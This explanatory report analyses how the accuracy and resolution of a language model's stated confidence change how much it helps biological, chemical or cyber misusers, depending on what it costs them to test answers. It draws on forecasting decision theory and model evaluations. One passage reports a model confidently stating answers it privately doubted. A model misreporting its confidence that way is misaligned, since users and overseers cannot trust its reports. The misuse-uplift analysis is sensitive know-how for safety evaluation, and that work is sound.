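# How the cost of checking an AI model's answers changes the hazard of its calibration in biological, chemical and cyber misuse

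## What do calibration, uplift and verification cost mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer technical questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of those answers could help a person who means harm. How much they help depends partly on how often the model is right, whether the user can tell right answers from wrong ones, and what it takes to check an answer by trying it. If the model's stated confidence is accurate, the user can skip some of that testing, so calibration matters for misuse as well as for ordinary work.

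Suppose two users each receive ten candidate answers to a problem, two of which are right. The first user can test all ten in an afternoon and will find both right answers whatever confidence the model expressed. A hint about where to start would save this user a few hours at most. The second user can test only one answer. Choosing at random gives this user a one in five chance of success, while a model that singled out the two right answers would make success certain. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but knowing which answers to trust helps the second user more because that user can't test them all.

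The claim that real misusers differ in the same way is inferred from this sort of arithmetic. No published experiment appears to have tested it directly by varying both a model's expressed confidence and the cost of checking its answers.

### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Resolution, which many machine-learning papers call discrimination, is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can be calibrated without having resolution. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a score of 0.6 to every answer. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not separate right answers from wrong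 ones.

Likewise, a model that states 20% for each of the ten answers is perfectly calibrated, since two of them are right. The second user learns that the odds are poor, which may be reason enough not to spend the money, but learns nothing about which answer to pick.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters devised to grade probability forecasts, measures this. Each answer's error is the difference between its stated probability p and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of the squared errors over all N answers, so lower is better. For the model that always states 20%, the two right answers contribute (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each and the eight wrong ones (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 each. The total is 1.60, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.16.

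The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, we group the answers by stated confidence. Group k holds n answers at confidence p, of which a share s were right, and S is the share of all answers that were right.

- Reliability is the average of (p − s)², with each group weighted by n/N. Despite the name it measures an error, and 0 is the best value.
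- Resolution is the average of (s − S)², weighted in the same way. It grows as the groups differ more from one another in how often they are right.
- Uncertainty is S(1 − S). It depends only on how often the model is right, and for the ten answers it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The table applies the split to three imaginary models, each with two right answers in ten. The last column gives the second user's chance of success when testing one of the answers with the highest stated confidence.

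| What the model states | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score | Chance that one test succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% for four answers, two of them right; 0% for the other six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 90% for the two right answers; 60% for the eight wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 100% |

The model in the bottom row is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is the most useful to a person who can run only one test, because its two right answers are at the top of its ranking. A safety evaluation that reported only calibration error, or only the Brier score, would rank the models' hazard in the wrong order for that user.

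Measured confidence signals show the same gap. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of scoring a small model's answers, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. When they prompted the model to rate itself, its ratings had an expected calibration error (the average distance between stated confidence and the share right) of 0.07, among the lowest they found, but a resolution of only 0.012. A scorer that they trained on the model's internal state had a calibration error of 0.22 and a resolution of 0.064. They tested their own method on one small model, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to larger systems. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The consensus among a model's answers and the confidence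 it stated in words had statistically indistinguishable calibration errors, but consensus had more than double the resolution. These pooled figures compare the signals on different sets of questions.

Resolution helps a user choose which answer to try first, but the user also needs calibration to judge whether even the best candidate is worth testing. Alves and Vermeersch point out that rescaling the scores can repair poor calibration afterwards, but no rescaling that keeps the order of the answers can supply missing resolution. The repair requires a record of answers already marked right or wrong, which a user who can run only one test cannot build alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that a judge who is completely confident and always wrong has full resolution, because the judgements still separate the cases perfectly. To benefit from this, a user would have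 to know to reverse the judgements.

For that reason, many studies report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the signal does no better than chance, and 1.0 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

### Abstention and refusal

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, which is called abstention. Refusal is declining because the request is harmful. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reserves "abstention" for questions that a model cannot reliably resolve, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reserves "refusal" for declining on safety or ethical grounds, but *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention"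 for both.

The difference is large for a misuser, because a refusal withholds right and wrong answers alike, while an abstention removes answers that are probably wrong and so makes the remaining ones more likely to be right. If the model in the table's middle row declined to give the six answers it rated at 0%, the second user would choose among the other four and succeed half the time. Abstention is in effect a confidence signal with two levels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this reading, finding that both the confidence that models stated and the confidence that researchers computed from the models' word probabilities predicted when the models would abstain.

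When a model with only moderate resolution abstains, it withholds right answers along with wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

Safety refusals and knowledge-based refusals look alike from the outside and partly share a mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six fairly small open models. Classifiers trained to spot safety refusals also spotted knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. Those trained on knowledge-based refusals spotted safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing. Training that changes how readily a model refuses could therefore also change how readily it abstains, at least in models of that size.

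Refusals also make a model's capabilities harder to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several biology scores from a version of the model without the usual safety training, because refusals had lowered the results.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of success, so it depends on what they could do without the model. In Anthropic's red teaming, where people deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model to judge how useful it is, experts rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts in the world could offer. These ratings grade the information a person receives, not how much more often people succeed. Measuring that takes a trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not.

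Confidence-driven uplift is the part of uplift that comes from knowing which answers to rely on, at a given accuracy. Suppose the second user would have a 5% chance of success without a model. The model that gives every answer 20% confidence raises that chance to 20%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The model in the middle row raises it to 50%, an uplift of 45 points. Since the two models are equally accurate, 30 of those points are confidence-driven. The first user, who can test everything, succeeds with either model, so none of that user's uplift is confidence-driven. The comparison must hold accuracy fixed because, if a newer model is both more accurate and better at marking its errors, both improvements raise uplift, and a trial of the whole model cannot separate their effects.

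### The parts of verification cost

Verification cost is everything a user spends or risks to find out whether one answer is right. It includes money and time. Work in silico, done wholly on a computer, may need little more than computing time, while wet-lab work, with physical materials, needs equipment, supplies and skilled people. A test that takes weeks also limits how many attempts fit into a plan, however much money is left. The risks include injury from dangerous materials and detection through an unusual purchase, an accident or an alarm.

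Each test adds expense and delay, and it also risks injury or detection, either of which can end the project at once. If every test carried a 10% chance of ending the project, a user would have only about a 35% chance of getting through ten tests (0.9 to the tenth power). So even a well-funded group may have a small test budget, which is the number of tests it can run before money, time or secrecy runs out. A misuser with a small test budget wants a high hit rate, which is the share of tested answers that prove right.

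The remaining part is the chance that the test misleads. A right answer can fail because somebody carried it out badly, and a wrong one can pass because the test measured the wrong thing. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the test passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a pass raises that chance to 50%, because right answers that pass (0.2 × 0.8) are as common as wrong answers that pass (0.8 × 0.2). If the model had given good reason to put the chance at 50% before the test, the same pass would have raised it to 80%. A trustworthy confidence signal therefore reduces the number of tests needed and also makes an unreliable test more informative.

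Professional evaluators also face this problem. Anthropic says the scoring in one of its automated biology evaluations may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work, and the company plans to retire the evaluation. An in silico check like this is inexpensive to run, but its result may be weak evidence of what would happen in a wet lab.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and uses the term "uplift" differently in each. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

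CB-2 concerns novel weapons. To meet it, a model must go beyond helping and "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing them. Anthropic describes this as a well-resourced team using the model for all the work from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was lower before the company changed its wording in 2026. It formerly covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Mythos 5, to be below CB-2 while stating that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore provide substantial uplift and still be judged below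 the threshold. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports the same decision for its successor.

The definition of CB-2 also includes "verification and validation" among the tasks the team must be able to accomplish with the model. On that wording, a model would not meet the threshold if it produced sound designs but the team still needed a specialist to tell which ones were sound.

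## How does the value of knowing which answers are right depend on the cost of a test?

A signal that marks the right answers saves a user from testing wrong ones, so it is worth more as tests get more expensive, but only up to a point. If a test costs almost as much as success is worth, even a right answer brings the user very little, and so does knowing that it is right. The signal is worth most at some intermediate cost, which we can find with a short calculation.

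### One answer and one test

Suppose a model gives a user one answer to a problem. The answer is right with probability p, testing it costs c, and success is worth V to the user, in the same units as c. The test succeeds if the answer is right and fails if it is wrong, and the user spends c either way.

Take a user who knows p but can't tell whether this particular answer is right. Testing brings pV − c on average and giving up brings 0, so the user tests only when pV is larger than c:

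payoff without a signal = max(0, pV − c)

Now suppose the model also marks the answer, without error, as right or wrong. The user then pays for a test only if the answer is right, which happens with probability p, and comes out ahead by V − c. For any c up to V:

payoff with a perfect signal = p(V − c)

The value of the signal is the difference between the two payoffs. When c is below pV, the user would test even without the signal, so the difference is p(V − c) − (pV − c) = c(1 − p), which is the cost of a test multiplied by the chance that the answer is wrong. When c is above pV, a user without the signal gives up, so the difference is p(V − c). The first expression rises with c and the second falls, so the value peaks where they meet, at c = pV, and reaches zero at c = V.

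The table shows this for V = 100 and p = 0.2. It includes a partial signal like that of the imaginary model that correctly gave four answers in ten a confidence of 50% and the other six 0%. The user sees 50% with probability 0.4 and then expects 50 − c from a test, so the payoff is 0.4 × max(0, 50 − c).

| Cost of a test | Payoff without a signal | Gain from the partial signal | Gain from a perfect signal |
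|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both gains peak at a test cost of 20. The partial signal becomes worthless at 50, because its best answers have only an even chance of being right, and an even chance of 100 is worth only 50. Better resolution therefore raises both the gain at each cost and the highest test cost at which the model is useful.

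The values of V and p, here and in the examples that follow, are invented, not estimates for a real weapon or attack. The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the user knows p, believes the signal, cares only about the average payoff and has no second answer to try, and that the test never gives a wrong result.

The peak does not depend on these particular formulas. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to a person who is indifferent between the options beforehand, and less as the person leans more strongly towards one of them. At c = pV the user is exactly indifferent between testing and giving up. The user leans heavily towards testing when c is very low and towards giving up when c is very high, so the signal is worth less in both cases.

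### The same problem in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used an equivalent calculation, the cost-loss model, since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who can pay C to protect against bad weather or risk losing L. If bad weather comes on a fraction o of occasions, the best a user can do without a forecast is to always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper, at an average expense of min(C, oL). With a perfect forecast, the user protects only when bad weather is coming and spends an average of oC. The forecast therefore saves C(1 − o) when C is at most oL, and o(L − C) when C is higher. These are the expressions derived above, with o in place of p and L in place of V.

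In the weather model, a user with a calibrated but imperfect forecast should act when the stated probability is higher than their own ratio of C to L. Richardson traces this rule to his *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000). Applied to misuse, the rule is that a user should test an answer when the model's confidence in it is higher than c/V. If the model is 50% confident in an answer, a user with c/V of 0.6 should ignore it, and a user with c/V of 0.01 should test it.

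Because the threshold differs from user to user, stated probabilities help more people than a yes-or-no forecast. In Richardson's data, yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead had up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast for users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3, but no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts for the same period had value over a much wider range of ratios.

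A language model that abstains below some fixed confidence works like a yes-or-no forecast. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the standard rule for when a classifier should abstain, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates as abstaining when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. A developer who sets that threshold for ordinary users will seldom match a misuser's c/V. If the misuser's ratio is lower, the model withholds some answers worth testing, and if it is higher, the model offers some that are not worth testing. An accurate stated percentage avoids both problems for the misuser. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when a system's confidence is estimated inexactly from data, and the c/V threshold has the same weakness.

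Richardson's results give another reason to distrust a single score. For a kind of heavy rain that fell on 2% of occasions, the forecasts had a Brier skill score (the improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the average frequency, with 1 as perfect) of only 0.06. Yet users with a low cost-loss ratio could get around 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. The Brier skill score equals the average value to a population whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it can be low even when a small group benefits greatly. An evaluator needs some idea of misusers' costs, as well as the model's score, to judge what the model's confidence is worth to them.

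### The user's gain and the harm to others

The calculation so far measures the signal's value to the person who uses it. The harm to others depends on how often that person succeeds, which doesn't change with the cost of a test in the same way as the signal's value.

With V = 100 and p = 0.2, a user whose test costs 1 will run it with or without a signal and succeed 20% of the time either way, so the signal saves money but doesn't change the danger to others. If the test costs 60, a user without the signal gives up and has no chance of success, while a user with a perfect signal succeeds 20% of the time. The user gains half as much from the signal at a cost of 60 as at a cost of 20, but at 60 the entire 20% chance of success is due to the signal.

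The effect on harm is therefore 0 when a test costs less than pV, and p when it costs between pV and V. With the partial signal, the effect falls back to 0 at a cost of 50. An analyst who looked for the greatest hazard by asking how much misusers would pay for a better signal would find the lower edge of the dangerous range and miss most of the rest.

Saved effort can still lead to harm if the user has something else to use it for. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk from four factors: the number of people or groups who try a given kind of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that the steps of an attempt succeed, and the damage from each success. When tests are cheap, the signal doesn't change the chance of success but can raise the number of attempts. If a test costs 1, the signal cuts average spending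 per answer from 1 to 0.2, so the same money covers five times as many answers. This leads to more attacks only if the cost of testing was limiting the user, and when tests are cheap, the limit may well have been something else.

### A limited number of tests

With many candidate answers and a small test budget, a user gets more from the signal than saved effort. If each tested answer is right with probability h, the hit rate, all n tests fail with probability (1 − h)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

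1 − (1 − h)^n

Suppose that the hit rate is 5% for answers picked at random and 30% for answers picked with the help of the model's confidence.

| Number of tests | Chance of success at a 5% hit rate | Chance of success at a 30% hit rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 25 |
| 6 | 26% | 88% | 62 |
| 10 | 40% | 97% | 57 |
| 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | less than 1 |

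For a user with 100 units to spend, these rows correspond to test costs of 100, about 16, 10 and 1. The absolute difference, which determines how many more attacks succeed, is greatest for a user who can afford about six tests. It is small when tests are very cheap, as in the one-answer case. A user who can afford only one test benefits most in relative terms, with a sixfold increase in the chance of success, but still fails 70% of the time.

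To raise the hit rate, the user also needs more answers to choose from. Going from 5% to 30% means discarding at least five answers in six, even if none of the discarded answers is right. For ten tests at the higher rate, the user therefore needs at least 60 answers. A model can write 60 answers quickly, but some problems don't have 60 different solutions worth considering.

The formula also assumes that each test has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results, but a model's answers to the same question may well share a mistake. Suppose the 5% is an average over ten problems, where half the answers to one problem are right and all the answers to the other nine are wrong. Ten tests on a randomly chosen problem then find a right answer about 10% of the time instead of 40%, and a hundred tests do no better. A signal that identified the one problem the model can answer would save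 the user many tests on the other nine, but it would not improve the chances on any given problem. To improve those chances, the model's confidence has to separate right from wrong answers to the same problem. An AUROC computed over a large set of unrelated questions may mostly measure how well the model separates easy questions from hard ones.

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) studies the order in which to open closed boxes when each has an uncertain reward and a fee for opening it. If every successful box would yield the same prize, the best one to open next is the one with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. When all tests of a model's answers cost the same, the ranking of the model's confidence is enough to follow this rule. When the costs differ, the actual probabilities matter too. Suppose one answer has 90% confidence and a test that costs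 30, while another has 60% confidence and a test that costs 15. The second should be tested first because it has more probability per unit of cost (4% against 3%). But if the model is overconfident and the true probabilities are 60% and 20%, the first is the better choice (2% against 1.3%). So a model that ranks its answers perfectly can still lead a user to test them in the wrong order.

Weitzman also notes that the same mathematics applies when opening a box may cause a catastrophic accident that ends the search and cancels the reward. A misuser who risks injury or arrest with each test is in a similar position. Suppose the prize is 100, a test costs 1, and the supply of answers is endless, with 20% of them right. Without accidents, a user who has no signal eventually succeeds, after five tests on average, and nets an average of 95. A perfect signal reduces this to one test and a net of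 99, so it adds only 4.

If each test also has a 10% chance of ending the project before it succeeds, the user without a signal succeeds 64% of the time and nets 61 on average. The user with a perfect signal succeeds 90% of the time and nets 89. The signal now adds 28, seven times as much as before, although the price of a test has not changed. A confidence signal can therefore be very valuable even when tests are cheap, if they are dangerous or hard to hide.

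Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking what is in it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that requirement and finds that both the order of inspection and the stopping point can change. A misuser, too, might act on an answer without testing it. If a test costs 10 and a failed attempt costs 50, then at 20% confidence the expected loss from acting untested is 40, so the test is worth running. At 90% confidence the expected loss is 5, and the user does better to skip the test. A trustworthy signal can therefore replace testing, and others then lose any chance the test gave them to notice the project.

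There is some evidence that people check a model's answers less when it displays its uncertainty. In a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one form of display led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Its conclusions concern the form of the display, so they don't settle how that interacts with the cost of a check.

### Errors in a long task

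Some projects have many steps that must all be right, with no feedback until the end. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, the whole plan is right with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If the model flags four out of five of its errors and the user repairs them, the error rate per step drops from 10% to 2%, and the plan is right with probability 0.98^10, or 82%.

When the only possible test is a complete run, c in the earlier calculation is the cost of that run. If each run starts with a fresh set of errors, the user needs about three runs per success without the flags and 1.2 with them. The flags also show which step was wrong, which a failed run doesn't. Where the user can cheaply test each step, they can find the same errors without the model's help.

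The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which Sinha, Arun and colleagues use it to show how small gains in accuracy per step add up. The chance of a flawless run falls below one half at the seventh step if each step is 90% accurate, and at the 35th if each is 98% accurate. They call the formula illustrative because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally accurate, and that the model never corrects its mistakes.

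Their experiments show where it breaks down. They had models look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Even small models could do a single step almost perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in their main test, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and one version of GPT-5 got through more than 2,100 steps. A 10% error rate is therefore too pessimistic for routine work by a current model, but it better describes steps that require knowledge the model doesn't reliably have.

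Errors also tend to cluster. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found them concentrated on a few hard steps. Suppose that eight of the ten steps are certain and the other two are right 59% of the time each. The plan again works 35% of the time, and repairing four in five errors raises this to 84%, much as before. But the improvement now depends entirely on the model's confidence on the two hard steps. If the model flags four in five of its errors on one of them and none on the other, the plan works only 54% of the time, even after the flagged errors are repaired. Resolution averaged over all ten steps could still look good in this case.

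When the model flags an answer as doubtful, the user still needs another way to find the right one, such as a reference book or a colleague. A novice who has neither learns only that the plan is probably flawed, and may abandon it.

### When doubt deters and confidence provokes

The derivation assumed that the user already knows how often the model is right. Real users may not know this, and then calibration affects whether they try at all, even when the model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

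In a hypothetical example, 100 would-be misusers each have one answer from a model that is right 20% of the time. A test costs 60 and success is worth 100, so an answer is worth testing only if its chance of being right is above 60%. The misusers believe whatever confidence the model states.

| What the model states | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
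| 90% for every answer | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 100% for the right answers, 0% for the wrong ones | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The model that assigns 20% to every answer deters everyone. The overconfident model leads to 100 attempts, which cost users 40 each on average, and to 20 successes, as many as the model with perfect resolution. Whether calibration adds to the hazard here therefore depends on which models we compare. Replacing the overconfident model with the calibrated but uninformative one would prevent all 20 successes, while replacing it with the perfectly resolved one would prevent only the 80 failures.

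Those failures also matter because they can injure people or alert the police. Users who fail may stop believing the model, which limits how long its overconfidence can prompt new attempts. When each user has several candidates but can run only a few tests, the last two rows are no longer equal, because the overconfident model doesn't help the user choose which candidates to test.

Calibration can also encourage misuse. If a user assumes that the model is nearly always wrong about difficult chemistry, a justified confidence of 70% can make an attempt that had seemed pointless worthwhile. The effect of calibrated confidence therefore depends on whether misusers initially overestimate or underestimate the model. Stanford's *Value-of-Information* states the simplest form of a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a person worse off. The overconfident model is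 an exception only because its users take its stated confidence at face value.

An honest statement of doubt should deter a user only when tests are expensive, which is also when the signal is of direct benefit. If a test costs 1 and success is worth 100, a 20% chance of success is well worth taking, and the user should not be put off by any honest estimate above 1%.

### Tests that mislead

A cheap test makes a confidence signal almost worthless only if the test is also reliable. If some wrong answers pass the test (false positives), that limits what repeated attempts can achieve, however many the user makes.

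Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this for computer code. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in one set of programming problems and at least 50 in another. They used the problems' standard tests as the imperfect check and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which solutions worked. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some did this so often that, even with unlimited attempts, they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

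The limit is easy to calculate for a user who keeps testing until an answer passes and then acts on it. Let a be the share of right answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass. The first answer to pass is right with probability

ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

This expression does not depend on the number of tests. With a = 80% and b = 20%, a hit rate of 5% gives a limit of 17%, and a hit rate of 30% gives 63%. So a user with an unlimited budget still gains 46 percentage points from the better signal. If the test passes only 1% of wrong answers, the limits are 81% and 97%, and the gain falls to 16 points.

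In practice, repeated failures also suggest that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues divide tasks into easy and hard ones and update the odds that a task is hard after each rejected answer. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the first answer is right and accepted 56% of the time, and wrong but accepted 11% of the time. If the test rejects the first two answers, the task is probably hard, and the third answer is more likely to be wrong but accepted (21%) than right and accepted (15%).

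They also varied the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. When a false positive did four times as much damage as a correct solution did good, none of the four models they examined gained from more than five attempts. At ten to one, their formal model showed that the best number of attempts was zero for almost every AI model, even if computing was free. The experiments cover only short programming tasks and the AI models of that time, and newer ones would presumably produce fewer false positives on those tasks. They describe the theoretical limit as independent of the domain, which follows from the algebra.

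For a misuser, the penalty is whatever follows from acting on a wrong answer that seemed to work. It may be small for someone who can try again unnoticed and very large for someone who gets one chance. A confidence signal helps both of them by raising h before the test, but not if it misses the same errors as the test, for example if the model is most confident in the wrong answers that pass.

Users may also have several tests to choose from. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) treats this as a learning problem, in which a system chooses among cheap, fallible checks and an expensive one that is always right, while keeping both kinds of error below set limits. The single cost c in the derivation is therefore a simplification even for legitimate users, who must weigh a test's cost against the strength of the evidence it gives.

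### Why the peak differs from one actor to another

The position of the peak at c = pV depends on who is asking, because c, p and V all vary from one user to another. A lone novice has no laboratory, colleagues or legal protection, so each test is expensive and risky. A state programme has trained staff and secure buildings, which make each test cheaper and safer, and it may place a far higher value on success. The table gives invented figures for three cases, assuming a perfect signal.

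| Actor and problem | V | p | c | Peak (pV) | Threshold (c/V) | Chance of success without and with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, known method | 100 | 20% | 60 | 20 | 60% | 0 and 20% |
| State programme, known method | 1,000 | 20% | 30 | 200 | 3% | 20% and 20% |
| State programme, novel problem | 1,000 | 2% | 30 | 20 | 3% | 0 and 2% |

With a known method, the novice's test cost is above the peak and the state programme's is far below it. The signal leads the novice to try instead of giving up, but it only saves the state money. On a novel problem the model is right much less often, which moves the peak down to 20, so a test that costs the state 30 is now above it.

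The novice and the state also differ in how much confidence they need in an answer before a test is worthwhile. The novice needs more than 60%, so a model helps only if it often gives answers with that much confidence and the confidence is justified. The state needs just over 3%, so it would benefit from a model that could reliably tell an idea with a 5% chance of being right from one with a 1% chance, even if the model gave low confidence to everything it proposed. An evaluation that looked only at high-confidence answers would miss this kind of help.

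A state programme may also benefit less from the model's confidence in its answers. Its specialists can reject many bad answers on sight, so the model's confidence helps only with answers they can't judge themselves. It would matter most where such specialists are scarce, which is the situation Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes.

Attitudes to risk also shift the threshold. Richardson shows that people who dislike risk will pay for protection against bad weather at a probability below the simple ratio. For a misuser, testing is the gamble, so a cautious misuser needs a confidence above c/V. Someone who doesn't mind being caught or killed has a lower c, and would test answers that others would not.

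None of this shows which actor poses the greater danger. In Murray and colleagues' terms, the number of actors and the damage from each success matter as much as the chance of success. A rise of 2 percentage points in the chance of success for one state working on a novel weapon could add more expected harm than a rise of 20 points for one novice with a familiar weapon, though enough novices could reverse that.

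## Do current models signal when they are right, and do people act on the signal?

Confidence-driven uplift requires a model that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and a user who acts on that confidence. On factual and exam-style questions, the better models' confidence is a useful but imperfect signal of whether they are right. A misuser would most want such a signal for predictions of new laboratory results, but in a 2026 benchmark, models' stated confidence gave almost no indication of which predictions were correct. People respond to how confident a model sounds, though the length of its answer also influences them.

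### How informative is a model's confidence?

Models differ widely in how well they judge their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions included spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk on a certain day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

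The Brier score also depends on accuracy, but Murphy's split shows how much of it is due to resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so its uncertainty term was 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its Brier score was 0.103, so its resolution must have been at least 0.040. One volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%, which implies a resolution of at least 0.103. The model could have matched that minimum only if its stated confidence was typically off by about 25 percentage points, so the volunteer was probably better at telling good answers from bad ones despite getting fewer right. A single volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. Part of the volunteer's resolution also came from telling types of question apart, since they got 92% of the spatial puzzles right and 28% of the unknowable facts.

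*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 older models, found that they were most overconfident on hard questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. The researchers compared these probabilities with official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. A user for whom a test is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20% would run it because of the stated figure and lose money on average.

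Models that reason at length before answering did much better on that task. Their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150 for the others.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values, which measure how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Most values for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85, though much of this evidence comes from models of the GPT-4 generation. Yona and colleagues consider this range too low for a developer who wants to remove errors by having the model abstain. Even at 0.85, a model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

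A misuser with many candidate answers can tolerate losing some right ones, as long as the answers that remain are more likely to be right than the average candidate. The table uses the earlier example, in which 5% of the candidates are right and the user keeps the one-sixth with the highest confidence. It assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that each test succeeds or fails independently.

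| AUROC of the model's confidence | Hit rate among the answers kept | Chance of at least one success in six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no signal) | 5% | 26% |
| 0.71 | about 12% | about 54% |
| 0.85 | about 20% | about 73% |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 30% | 88% |

A signal as strong as those researchers have already measured would therefore double or nearly triple this user's chance of success. But researchers measured those signals across different questions, and confidence may be much less reliable for ranking competing answers to the same problem.

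Abstention gives a cleaner comparison, because some models have equal knowledge but differ in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject accurately 38.8% of the time. Llama gave false descriptions 30.0% of the time and abstained on the rest, while Gemma gave false ones 58.7% of the time and almost never abstained. Of the answers each model gave, 56% of Llama's and 40% of Gemma's were right. Both models gave the same number of right answers, so the whole difference comes from Llama abstaining more often instead of giving a false description.

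The most capable models do not always abstain more. Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that it came only 15th on a companion measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without reference material, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In those cases the model had some information about its own reliability that the user did not receive.

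### Why models guess

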